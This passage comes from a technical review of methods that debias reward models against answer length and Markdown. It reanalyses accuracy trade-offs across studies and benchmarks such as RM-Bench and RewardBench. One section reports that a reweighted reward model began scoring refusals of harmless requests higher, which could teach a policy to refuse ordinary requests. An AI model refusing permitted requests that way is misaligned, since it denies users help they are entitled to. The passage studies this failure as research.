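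GPT-4o also compared answers from policies trained on each debiased reward model with those from a baseline policy trained on the ordinary one. The balanced-data policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. The two-head policy won 28% and lost 31%, and ALBM's won 37% and lost 28%. These are a model's judgments rather than human ones, and the reported percentages suggest only about 100 prompts. With that many, the standard error of wins minus losses is about 8 percentage points, so only the balanced-data policy clearly differs from the baseline.

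### Why earlier studies found different costs

Chen and colleagues had reported a much smaller loss of accuracy for the same two-head design. On OpenAssistant, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%, while the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03. They called the drop in accuracy insignificant given how much the correlation had fallen and that the longer answer was preferred in 66% of the test pairs.

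Their split accuracies suggest why the 0.9-point loss was so small. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on aligned pairs and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on conflicting ones. The gap between the two shrank from 47.5 points to 37.0, so by this measure most of the length preference survived. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, the same design reversed the gap. Part of the remaining gap on OpenAssistant may be legitimate, if the longer answers there were often clearly better. Even so, the 0.9-point loss came from a fairly mild change in which answers the model picks, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a reward model would lose by ignoring length.

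The loss of 0.9 points may also be noise. The split accuracies put $d$ at 0.05 or more. At $d = 0.05$, the test set needs about 2,500 pairs for that loss to reach two standard errors, and at $d = 0.10$ it needs about 4,900. Chen and colleagues turned every ranking of $k$ answers into $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so five ranked answers yield ten pairs that share a prompt. Those pairs aren't independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of pairs.

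Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT in the same way as Bu and colleagues and ended with almost the same correlation (−0.13 versus −0.11), but their accuracy fell by 8.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Bu and colleagues. The base models and training set-ups differed, so a loss of this kind depends on the particular training run as much as on the method.

Some of the accuracy loss has little to do with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, while the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. In another experiment on WebGPT, they kept only about half of the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had been unsure. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points and the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.67. Bu and colleagues report a similar case in which no data was discarded. With Vicuna-13B, the two-head design lowered accuracy by 4.6 points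 and the correlation only from 0.27 to 0.23. If a model loses accuracy but relies on length about as much as before, greater invariance can't explain the loss. Lost data, or a training objective that interferes with learning preferences, is a better guess.

### Claims of no loss

The simplest method is still the clearest case of reducing the correlation without a measured loss of accuracy. Singhal and colleagues add training pairs that contrast a relevant answer with an answer to an unrelated prompt, which works on Stack as well as on WebGPT. On Stack, accuracy rose from 70% to 72.6% and the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.37. On RLCD, accuracy stayed at 80% and the correlation fell to 0.43. The method adds training pairs, whereas balancing removes them, but it leaves much of the correlation in place.

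Shen and colleagues also report an improvement, using a second, smaller network to absorb the effect of length. The accuracy of a reward model built on BLOOMZ, another open language model, rose from 66.9% to 67.5% on HH, and its rank correlation with length fell from 0.39 to 0.24. They describe the gain as significant, but "no detectable loss" is a fairer description, because at $d = 0.10$ a gain of 0.6 points would need about 11,500 independent test pairs to reach two standard errors.

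Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, try to avoid the trade-off by changing what the model compares. An ordinary training pair has one prompt and two answers. They add pairs with one answer and two prompts, one of which contains an extra length requirement. The model learns to score an answer that annotators chose higher under the original prompt, and a rejected answer higher under the prompt with the requirement. These labels make sense if the chosen answer breaks its requirement and the rejected answer meets its own. Since both sides of the pair have the same answer, a fixed bonus for length cancels out, and the model has to learn length as a requirement that a prompt can include.

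The idea shares the aim of ALBM's prompt-dependent weight, and it needs no other language model to write new answers. Cai and colleagues report that the resulting reward models outperform an ordinary one, the two-head design and the mismatched-pair method across several model families. This lead would be evidence that debiasing need not reduce preference accuracy only if it held on human-labelled pairs and exceeded the paired error.

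In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) claim to reduce length bias without compromising general performance. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini write versions with the same content at a different length, and with different content at the same length. A reference reward model then scored them. If shortening the model's preferred answer reversed its choice, Kim and colleagues concluded that length had driven the original preference, and trained the new model to prefer the other answer. No person compared the two texts, so the new label depends on the reward model's reversal and on the assumption that the shortened version kept everything of value.

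Their human test used Chatbot Arena votes, but only from pairs in which the winning answer was clearly shorter. The baseline agreed with voters on 24.9% of these pairs, and the fully retrained model agreed on 49.3%. This is a large reduction in bias, but 49.3% is about what random guessing would score. Because the test excluded pairs in which the longer answer won, the overall change in agreement can't be computed.

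Kim and colleagues measured general performance on RewardBench, a curated benchmark rather than a sample of votes. Average accuracy went from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the baseline had no measured overall skill to lose. Results also shifted considerably between categories. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while accuracy on safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%. The paper describes this as more balanced performance, but the debiased model no longer beat chance on chat.

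The table collects the main figures. The correlations can be compared within a row but only loosely between studies, because Singhal and colleagues averaged theirs over answers to the same prompt and the others did not.

| Test set | Who labelled it | Study and method | Accuracy before and after (%) | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Annotators | Bu and colleagues, balancing | 62.2 → 59.1 | 0.51 → −0.11 |
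| WebGPT | Annotators | Bu and colleagues, two heads | 62.2 → 57.9 | 0.51 → −0.07 |
| WebGPT | Annotators | Bu and colleagues, ALBM | 62.2 → 63.2 | 0.51 → −0.02 |
| WebGPT | Annotators | Singhal and colleagues, balancing | 61.5 → 52.6 | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| WebGPT | Annotators | Singhal and colleagues, mismatched pairs | 61.5 → 62.5 | 0.72 → 0.35 |
| rm-static | Annotators | Bu and colleagues, two heads | 63.4 → 63.1 | 0.66 → 0.23 |
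| rm-static | Annotators | Bu and colleagues, ALBM | 63.4 → 65.1 | 0.66 → 0.32 |
| OpenAssistant | Annotators | Chen and colleagues, two heads | 70.1 → 69.2 | 0.45 → −0.03 |
| HH | Annotators | Shen and colleagues, second network | 66.9 → 67.5 | 0.39 → 0.24 |
| Chatbot Arena, shorter winners only | Site visitors | Kim and colleagues, rewritten answers | 24.9 → 49.3 | Accuracy is itself the bias measure |
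| Stack | Upvotes | Singhal and colleagues, balancing | 70.0 → 61.9 | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| Stack | Upvotes | Bu and colleagues, two heads | 60.7 → 54.4 | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| RLCD | Language model | Singhal and colleagues, balancing | 80.0 → 73.1 | 0.67 → 0.62 |

Where annotators supplied the labels and accuracy fell little or not at all, the model usually kept a good part of its length preference. This appears as a correlation of 0.2 to 0.35 in four of the rows, and as a gap between aligned and conflicting pairs for ALBM on WebGPT and the two-head model on OpenAssistant. In the annotator-labelled rows where the length preference disappeared entirely, accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points. We would expect this pattern if annotators somewhat favour longer answers, for good reasons or bad. The evidence comes from a handful of small reward models, most with about 7 billion parameters.

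The small changes in the table can't show that any method preserves accuracy, because a difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the test was small. To support a claim of "no loss", a researcher should set the largest acceptable loss and show that the data rule out anything larger. If that limit is one percentage point and the observed change is exactly zero, doing so with 95% confidence takes about 2,700 independent pairs when $d$ is 0.10 and about 6,800 when $d$ is 0.25. Bu and colleagues' figures imply that $d$ was at least 0.25 for the methods that completely removed the length preference.

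## How debiasing moves accuracy between the splits of RM-Bench

RM-Bench includes each answer in several styles, so it shows which kinds of pairs a reward model judges more or less accurately after debiasing reduces the influence of length and Markdown. The benchmark can't show whether the model still agrees with people, because it labels answers by correctness.

### How the benchmark builds its pairs

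Earlier benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both answers for most prompts, so that the two differ mainly in correctness.

RM-Bench labels responses differently in each domain. For chat, the researchers used GPT-4o's answer to a factual question as the correct response, and had the same model insert an error into it to make the incorrect one. Human annotators checked both versions, and the researchers dropped any prompt where either check failed. For maths and code, they sampled many solutions and used known answers and unit tests to pick a correct and an incorrect one.

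RM-Bench has two kinds of safety prompt. Some only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. These should get a full reply, and the wrong answer is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under an over-cautious system prompt. Others are harmful and should be refused, and the wrong answer is a harmful reply from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for maths, 157 safety prompts that should be answered and 284 that should be refused.

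Each answer then comes in three styles. GPT-4o writes long Markdown by default, so the original serves as the Markdown version. The researchers had GPT-4o strip the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that to make a concise one. In chat, the correct answers average 423 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) in Markdown, 351 in the detailed plain version and 40 in the concise one. The concise versions leave out information, so they differ from the detailed ones in content as well as style. Correct and wrong answers are also imperfectly matched in length, since the wrong detailed plain answers in chat average 406 tokens.

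### One prompt in nine pairings

In one of the chat prompts, a user asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answers describe the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong ones name quantum entanglement instead. The three correct and three wrong versions make nine pairings.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for the right concept, 3 points for detail and 2 more for Markdown. Each cell below shows the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's, and the model gets the pair right when the number is positive.

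| Correct answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | +1 | −2 | −4 |
| Detailed | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| Markdown | +6 | +3 | +1 |

The three cells below the diagonal form the Easy split, where the correct answer has the richer style. The diagonal is the Normal split, and the three cells above it are the Hard split. This model scores 100% on Easy and Normal and 0% on Hard. If it stopped rewarding style, every cell would be +1 and it would get all nine pairs right.

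Now suppose the model wrongly gives the extra point to entanglement. With its style bonuses, it gets all three Easy pairs right and the other six pairs wrong. Removing the bonuses makes it get all nine wrong, so its Easy accuracy falls from 100% to 0% even though the way it scores the physics has not changed.

A fully invariant model would be equally accurate on all three splits, so debiasing should lower Easy accuracy and raise Hard accuracy towards the Normal level. The responses in a Normal pair don't differ in the cue, so a fall in Normal accuracy is a warning that the model has lost some ability to judge content.

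Real reward models can behave much like the imaginary one. Liu and colleagues report one model's scores for similar answers about the cat. The correct concise answer got 4.48, the wrong concise answer got 4.47, and a wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics got 4.66.

### Results from the original study

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score, with 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. A few models did better on Hard than on Easy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for instance, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, which suggests that it scored plainer answers higher. So a high Hard score can come from a bias against length and formatting as well as from good judgement.

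The RM-Bench paper also tests whether benchmark scores predict policy performance. It compares the scores of four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the maths, code and safety results of policies trained against them. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench.

The researchers call this correlation strong in the abstract, but the evidence is thin. The p-values are consistent with twelve data points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task. With so few points, a 95% interval around 0.55 runs from about zero to 0.85, which easily includes RewardBench's figure. The researchers also used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, explaining that code answers tend to share one style. A different choice could have produced a different correlation. They caution that the link may not hold for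 policies with other base models or training methods.

### Reweighting training pairs by their effect on the splits

Wang and colleagues used the splits to decide how much each training pair should count. Their method, *patterning*, starts with a normally trained reward model, in this case Gemma 2 9B trained on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference data. They then moved the network's weights in small random steps, while pulling them back towards the trained values, and recorded 400 snapshots.

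The snapshots differ slightly in how well they fit each training pair and each RM-Bench split. If those that fit a certain pair better also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight in training should lower the Hard loss. The *susceptibility* of a split's loss $\phi$ to pair $j$ expresses this as a covariance across snapshots:

$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_j - L),$$

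where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ is the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should reduce the loss on the split.

The researchers next choose a target, a list of the changes they want in the split losses. The simpler version has three entries, $(2, -1, -2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard. It asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on the other two. Collecting all the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$, they compute a weight for each pair:

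$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j.$$

Here $d\mu$ is the target, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse that finds the smallest reweighting expected to produce the requested changes. Finally, they retrain the reward model with these weights. When a pair's weight is negative, as it was for 5.3% of pairs, they swap the chosen and rejected answers and use the weight's absolute value.

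The calculation is only reliable for small changes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they go well beyond that range. They treat the formula's direction as useful and tune the strength by experiment. The target also includes worse performance on Easy, so the resulting fall doesn't show how much Easy accuracy a reward model must lose when it relies less on style.

### A flat overall score

The table gives average accuracy over five training runs with different random seeds, with standard errors for the changes. RewardBench 2 is a newer version of RewardBench whose prompts and answers are independent of both RM-Bench and the training data.

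| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Change | −14.0 ± 1.4 | −1.5 ± 0.4 | +14.2 ± 1.2 | −0.4 ± 0.4 | −1.4 ± 0.4 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Change | −5.6 ± 0.9 | +0.6 ± 0.5 | +10.2 ± 1.2 | +1.7 ± 0.4 | −4.3 ± 0.5 |

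Wang and colleagues correctly describe the three-target version as preserving overall accuracy, but full invariance with no other loss would have raised it by 3.7 points. The original model would then have scored 70.6% on every split. RM-Bench has as many Easy pairs as Hard ones, so a model that follows style alone gets exactly half of the style-mismatched pairs right. A model that judges those pairs by content should do better if its judgement is better than chance. But the three-target version's gain on Hard and loss on Easy cancelled out, so its accuracy across the two splits was no higher than the original model's.

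The breakdown by domain shows why. Each cell gives Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy.

| Domain | Ordinary training | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 / 73.2 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 74.3 / 65.9 | 88.5 / 77.7 / 42.0 |
| Code | 73.0 / 52.2 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 52.9 / 29.4 | 70.9 / 52.0 / 31.2 |
| Maths | 88.7 / 60.6 / 21.4 | 77.3 / 58.4 / 35.2 | 71.5 / 58.8 / 44.1 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 / 98.6 / 96.9 | 92.8 / 99.4 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.0 / 97.7 |
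| Safety, should reply | 96.3 / 92.2 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 75.4 / 89.1 | 94.6 / 93.2 / 84.7 |

With three targets, the overall gap between Easy and Hard is 17 points, but no single domain is close to that average. The gap is still 44 points in code, almost the same as before debiasing, and 42 in maths. On safety prompts that deserve a reply, it is −37, a clear overcorrection. The model has a strong preference for style in code and maths and a strong aversion to it on these safety prompts, which the average makes look like a mild preference.

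Accuracy on Easy and Hard is now nearly equal in Chat, but even a gap of zero between them wouldn't establish invariance. Both are more than 8 points below Normal, and a fully invariant model would score the same on all three. Style must still be affecting the scores, sometimes in favour of the richer answer and sometimes against it, in a way that leaves Easy and Hard with similar error rates. Some of this effect could be legitimate, because the detailed answers contain more information.

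In code, debiasing is limited by how poorly the model judges content. The original model got only 52.2% of Normal pairs right, so it could barely tell working code from broken code when the styles matched. If it had stopped using style, it would have scored about 52% on all three splits, and its overall accuracy would hardly have changed. It is less clear why patterning also failed to reduce the style preference in code. Detailed code answers are only about 25% longer than concise ones, while detailed chat answers are almost nine times as long, so pairs that teach the model to ignore large differences in length may have little effect on code.

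### Why the model began to prefer refusals

Accuracy fell most, by 44.1 points, on Easy pairs for safety prompts that should be answered. Each of these pairs contains a helpful answer and a refusal in a plainer style. The retrained model scored the helpful answer higher in only 52.2% of them. A policy trained against this model could learn to refuse harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues searched the Skywork data for typical refusal phrases to find training pairs with the same pattern. They found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer had more than twice as many words. The average weight was 0.27 for these pairs, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, so the second round of training taught the model to prefer the refusal in those pairs.

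Other pairs whose chosen answer was more than twice as long, but whose rejected answer was not a refusal, had an average weight of 0.56. This suggests that length explains about 60% of the drop and the other 40% is specific to refusals. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from the part of WildGuard with harmless prompts that sound suspicious.

To test this explanation, the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1, left the other pairs' weights unchanged, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the affected Easy pairs then fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and accuracy on the Normal pairs fell by 4.5 points instead of 16.8. Reweighting the 2,112 pairs therefore caused most of the drop in accuracy.

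The correction also improved the model's average accuracy across the three splits. The change on Easy went from −14.0 to −10.9 points and the change on Normal from −1.5 to +0.1, while the gain on Hard rose slightly to 14.6. The average change is now a gain of about 1.3 points instead of a loss of 0.4, so less than 3% of the training data had been hiding an improvement. The RewardBench 2 average did not show the problem, since it was 76.0% both with and without the correction.

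### Fifteen targets and a larger loss elsewhere

The second version of patterning sets separate targets for Easy, Normal and Hard in each of the five domains, so a large improvement in one domain can't make up for damage in another. Accuracy on Easy pairs whose prompts deserve a reply fell by only 1.7 points, and overall accuracy rose.

On RewardBench 2, however, this version lost 4.3 points, about three times as much as the simpler one. One likely reason is that fifteen targets allow a closer fit to the particular prompts of RM-Bench. Another is that the fifteen-target weights vary more widely and reverse the labels of 18.1% of the training pairs, about 13,500, and many of those labels were presumably right.

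The method also gave less weight to the Magpie Ultra data, in which an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answers and a base model wrote the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues found that these pairs generally lower the losses on RM-Bench, but help more on Easy than on Hard. When the target includes a higher Easy loss, the method will give such pairs less weight even if training on them is useful. This may have contributed to the drop on RewardBench 2, though no experiment tested it.

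Over five seeds, a gentler three-entry target, $(4, -1, -2)$ at lower strength, raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points, lowered Easy accuracy by 6.8, and changed RewardBench 2 accuracy by −0.2 ± 0.6. The gain on Hard was nearly the same as with fifteen targets, with no detectable loss on RewardBench 2, which gives some reason to doubt that a large gain on Hard must come with large losses elsewhere. The problem with refusals remained, however. In a single run, accuracy on Easy prompts that deserve a reply still fell by 24.9 points.

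### Could a simple length correction do the same?

The weights from the three-target version correlate at −0.23 with how many more words the chosen answer has than the rejected one. They also correlate with lists and headers, but those correlations nearly vanish among pairs of similar length. This suggests that the three-target version mostly corrects for length, and raises the question of whether it is necessary to estimate the susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

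Wang and colleagues therefore tried weights that depend only on the difference in word count. In a single run, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.3% on Easy and from 70.0% to 66.7% on Normal, but rose from 42.0% to 72.0% on Hard. The model had begun to prefer short answers. Although it had the highest Hard accuracy in the study, its score on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points, while a patterned model in the same comparison lost 1.5.

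The comparison shows that this length correction was much too strong, but not that every length correction would do worse than patterning. The comparison was also unequal because the researchers tuned patterning but not the length correction, whose strength they set by a rule derived from the patterning weights. They note that another setting might give a stable trade-off.

### Using the same weights for other models

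Wang and colleagues tested whether the weights depend on the model that produced them by using those from Gemma 2 9B to train three other reward models. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over seeds.

| Model | Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Three targets | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fifteen targets | −9.3 | −2.0 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
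| Gemma 2 27B | Three targets | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Fifteen targets | −1.1 | +0.4 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three targets | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fifteen targets | −3.9 | −2.1 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

The gains on Hard carried over well within the Gemma family. With fifteen targets, the 27B model gained 6.7 points on Hard and lost almost nothing on Easy, the best trade-off in the table. Most of the benefit disappeared on Llama, where the fifteen-target weights raised Hard accuracy by only 1.9 points, with a standard error of 1.1. They still lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points, about as much as on Gemma 2 9B, so the harm from these weights seems to transfer more reliably than the benefit.

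### SteerRM, which edits the model as it scores

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) locates a reward model's preference for formatting using 500 generated pairs of answers with identical wording, one with Markdown and one without. It runs the pairs through the model and uses sparse autoencoders to find the ten internal features that respond to Markdown most strongly and consistently. Whenever the model scores an answer, *SteerRM* sets those features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest.

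Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, debiasing raised accuracy on Hard by an average of 7.3 points and lowered accuracy on Easy by an average of 5.1. Tulu-3-8B-RM had the largest gain, with changes of −5.5 points on Easy, −0.2 on Normal, +10.3 on Hard and +1.6 overall. Its gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 58 points to 42, so most of the style preference remained.

Normal accuracy fell in all six models, by about one point on average and by 2.2 points at most, though Sun and colleagues describe it as stable. Removing a pure style bonus shouldn't affect these pairs, so the method probably discards a little information about content too. The autoencoders may be partly responsible, since they were trained on the base language model and only approximately reconstruct a reward model's activations.

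Two further experiments show how a method can achieve a high Hard score by damaging the model. Suppressing features found in the Skywork reward model in Tulu raised Tulu's accuracy on Hard by 28.4 points, almost three times as much as suppressing Tulu's own features. But Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal from 73.8% to 63.4%. In the Skywork model, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, without separating it into features, raised Hard to 81.5% but reduced Easy to 20.8% and Normal to 54.0%, which is close to guessing.

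Wang and colleagues compare their 14.2-point gain on Hard with SteerRM's 10.3-point gain on Tulu. They also mention SteerRM's 13.2-point gain on the Skywork model, where Sun and colleagues had selected the features using RM-Bench's answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is the fairer comparison because patterning uses the benchmark too. By that comparison, the two methods gain about the same on Hard. SteerRM lost 6.9 points on Easy and gained 2.0 overall, a better trade-off than the three-target version's, and it needs no retraining.

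But the reward models differ, and SteerRM's results depend on which features it selects. On the Skywork model, SteerRM gained 1.4 points on Hard with features from 100 generated pairs, 9.2 with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000. Differences of a few points between the methods therefore mean little. SteerRM also has no published score on RewardBench 2, where the patterned models lost accuracy.

### From RM-Bench to ordinary preference data

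RM-Bench gives equal weight to Easy and Hard, but people usually choose the longer answer. The table uses the accounting identity from earlier in the report to estimate how the same changes would affect accuracy on a dataset in which 60% of the pairs are aligned. It also gives the break-even share of aligned pairs, above which the intervention lowers accuracy. The final row is a hypothetical case in which the ordinary Gemma 2 9B model has its Normal accuracy on every split.

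| Intervention | Easy | Hard | Break-even share | Change at 60% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets | −14.0 | +14.2 | 50% | −2.7 |
| Three targets, refusal pairs corrected | −10.9 | +14.6 | 57% | −0.7 |
| Fifteen targets | −5.6 | +10.2 | 65% | +0.7 |
| SteerRM on Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | +10.3 | 65% | +0.8 |
| Complete invariance, nothing else lost | −17.0 | +28.2 | 62% | +1.1 |

These figures are only an illustration. They leave out pairs with matching styles and assume that accuracy on aligned and conflicting pairs would change as much as it did on Easy and Hard, respectively. Real pairs rarely contrast a 40-token summary with a 400-token answer, and human labels reflect taste as well as correctness. Such estimates can also rank versions wrongly, since the fifteen-target version looks better than the three-target one in this table but did worse on RewardBench 2.

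Still, the last row suggests that invariance need not reduce accuracy much for a model that judges content well, even when the labels tend to favour the response with the stronger style. Wang and colleagues reproduce published scores for a later Skywork model, trained on a much larger curated dataset, which reached 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard. A model with such high Normal accuracy would lose very little accuracy on Easy if it ignored style.

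### A benchmark that was both target and test

The strongest reservation about patterning's results is that Wang and colleagues computed the weights from the model's losses on all 1,327 RM-Bench prompts and then measured success on the same prompts. The reward model never trained on the benchmark's answers, and three targets leave little room to adapt to individual prompts. But the gains on Hard were still achieved by aiming at the benchmark, and they could be smaller on a new set of similar prompts. The transfer experiments don't settle this, because they change the model but use the same prompts.

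RewardBench 2 is a better check, but it isn't fully independent either. The researchers looked at its scores when they chose the targets and the strength, which they acknowledge makes it a validation set. Its losses may therefore be somewhat larger for a user who applies the method without that guidance. The five seeds don't help here, because they capture the variation between training runs but not the effect of picking the best-looking settings from a search. A cleaner experiment would compute the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts, test on the other half, and measure preference accuracy on human votes that weren't used to choose the settings.

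## Comparing standard benchmarks and choosing the strength of debiasing

Researchers who claim that debiasing does not reduce preference accuracy often cite scores on RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024). A higher score may mean that the model judges answers better, but it can also result from the benchmark's particular mix of long and short answers. The same problem affects the choice of debiasing strength, since researchers often pick the setting with the best benchmark score.

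### What RewardBench contains

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, in four subsets. Chat mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a weaker model's. Chat Hard has less obvious pairs, many with a wrong answer that looks attractive. Safety covers harmful requests and harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Reasoning pairs correct maths and code with incorrect versions. Most labels follow from how each pair was built rather than from a vote. The overall score is the average accuracy over the four subsets.

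Most preference datasets favour longer answers, but RewardBench favours shorter ones. According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, always picking the shorter answer gets 60% on the whole benchmark and 90% on Chat Hard. If the 60% is an average over subsets, like the official score, the rule averages about 50% on the other three. A large gain on Chat Hard is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, because a model can get it just by scoring shorter answers higher.

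RewardBench 2 (2025) tests factuality, following precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Most of its tasks offer four answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. None of the studies in this section reports a score on it.

The same changes in accuracy can lower or raise a model's overall score, depending on the share of aligned pairs in the test. Those in Wang and colleagues' three-target model would lower the score by 2.7 points on a test with 60% aligned pairs but raise it by 2.9 points on one with 40%. Before concluding that a method improves accuracy on RewardBench, a reader should check how often the longer answer is right in each subset, and whether accuracy changed on both kinds of pair.

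### Correcting the scores of 33 reward models

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* treats each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, the researchers fit a smooth curve $\hat b(\ell)$ through the scores of many answers, plotted against their length $\ell$ in characters. They then subtract the difference between two points on the curve from the difference between two scores:

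$$\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \gamma\,\big[\hat b(\ell_1) - \hat b(\ell_2)\big].$$

The main experiments set the strength $\gamma$ to 1. At this strength, if answers of 1,500 characters score 0.8 on average and answers of 500 characters score 0.3, debiasing lowers the score of a 1,500-character answer by 0.5 relative to that of a 500-character answer.

Fitting the curve alone raised the RewardBench score by about 2.9 points on average over 33 reward models. Only five models got worse, none by much more than a point. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from a version that applies a fixed length penalty before fitting the curve. The method needs no training or labels, and in a stress test a few hundred answers were enough to fit a useful curve.

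It also assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. The researchers point out that this is not true of RewardBench, where the shorter answer is right more often. They found the best average gain at $\gamma = 1.4$, where the correction goes past zero correlation and makes the models favour short answers. That setting suits RewardBench but would overcorrect on data where people somewhat prefer longer answers.

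The models that had favoured length most also gained most. On Chat Hard, the correlation between a model's length preference and its gain was 0.76. The researchers take this as a sign that the method corrects biased models and leaves others alone. But the shorter answer is right nine times in ten on this subset, so any method that reduces a length preference would produce the same pattern.

The closest evidence on human preferences comes from a different task. The researchers used eight reward models to rank 184 language models by their answers to 805 prompts, then compared these rankings with those from GPT-4 and from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Calibration generally brought the rankings closer to both. The highest rank correlation with the August 2024 Arena ranking after calibration was 0.951.

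This is evidence of agreement with voters, but only about which language models are better overall. A ranking averages over hundreds of answers, so many errors on single pairs can cancel out. The GPT-4 ranking already includes a length correction, and the calibrated rankings usually agreed better with a length-adjusted version of the Arena ranking than with the raw one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from comparing rankings that both correct for length.

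### The same correction on RewardBench and RM-Bench

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applies this calibration to two reward models and tests them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The models are FsfairX, built on Llama 3, and GRM, a smaller model built on Gemma 2.

Their RewardBench percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs, so we can work out the test's composition. Of the 2,410 pairs, the right answer was longer in 885, shorter in 1,210, and the same length in 315. Excluding pairs of equal length, only 42% were aligned, meaning that the right answer was longer.

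For FsfairX, calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench from 86.7% to 90.1%. The model got 15 fewer aligned pairs right and 97 more conflicting pairs right. RewardBench's mix of pairs explains only part of this gain. If accuracy on each kind of pair changed as it did on RewardBench, overall accuracy would still rise by about 2.2 points on a test with 60% aligned pairs.

On RM-Bench, debiasing left FsfairX's overall accuracy at 71.3%, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on Easy and raised it from 49.8% to 80.1% on Hard. The model now did best when the wrong answer was the longer and more heavily formatted one, so it had begun to favour short, plain answers. This shift was barely visible on RewardBench, where accuracy on aligned pairs fell by only 1.7 points.

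A likely reason is that RewardBench's aligned pairs are too easy. FsfairX got 95.1% of them right before calibration, presumably many by margins too wide to be reversed by removing a length bonus. RM-Bench's right and wrong answers are closer in content, so a length correction changes many more choices.

Calibration shifted GRM's length preference in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. On RewardBench, its overall accuracy barely changed, but it moved slightly towards longer answers, getting six more aligned pairs right and 12 fewer conflicting ones. On RM-Bench, the same method moved it strongly towards shorter answers, and its accuracy fell 17.2 points on Easy and rose 21.3 points on Hard.

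This can happen if the method fits a new curve to each benchmark's answers, as in the original study. GRM was about equally accurate on both kinds of RewardBench pair, at 89.9% and 89.3%. Because shorter answers are right more often on RewardBench, a model that scores only content will tend to score them higher. The calibration treats this as a bias against length and compensates for it. A correction fitted to one collection of answers may therefore be wrong for another.

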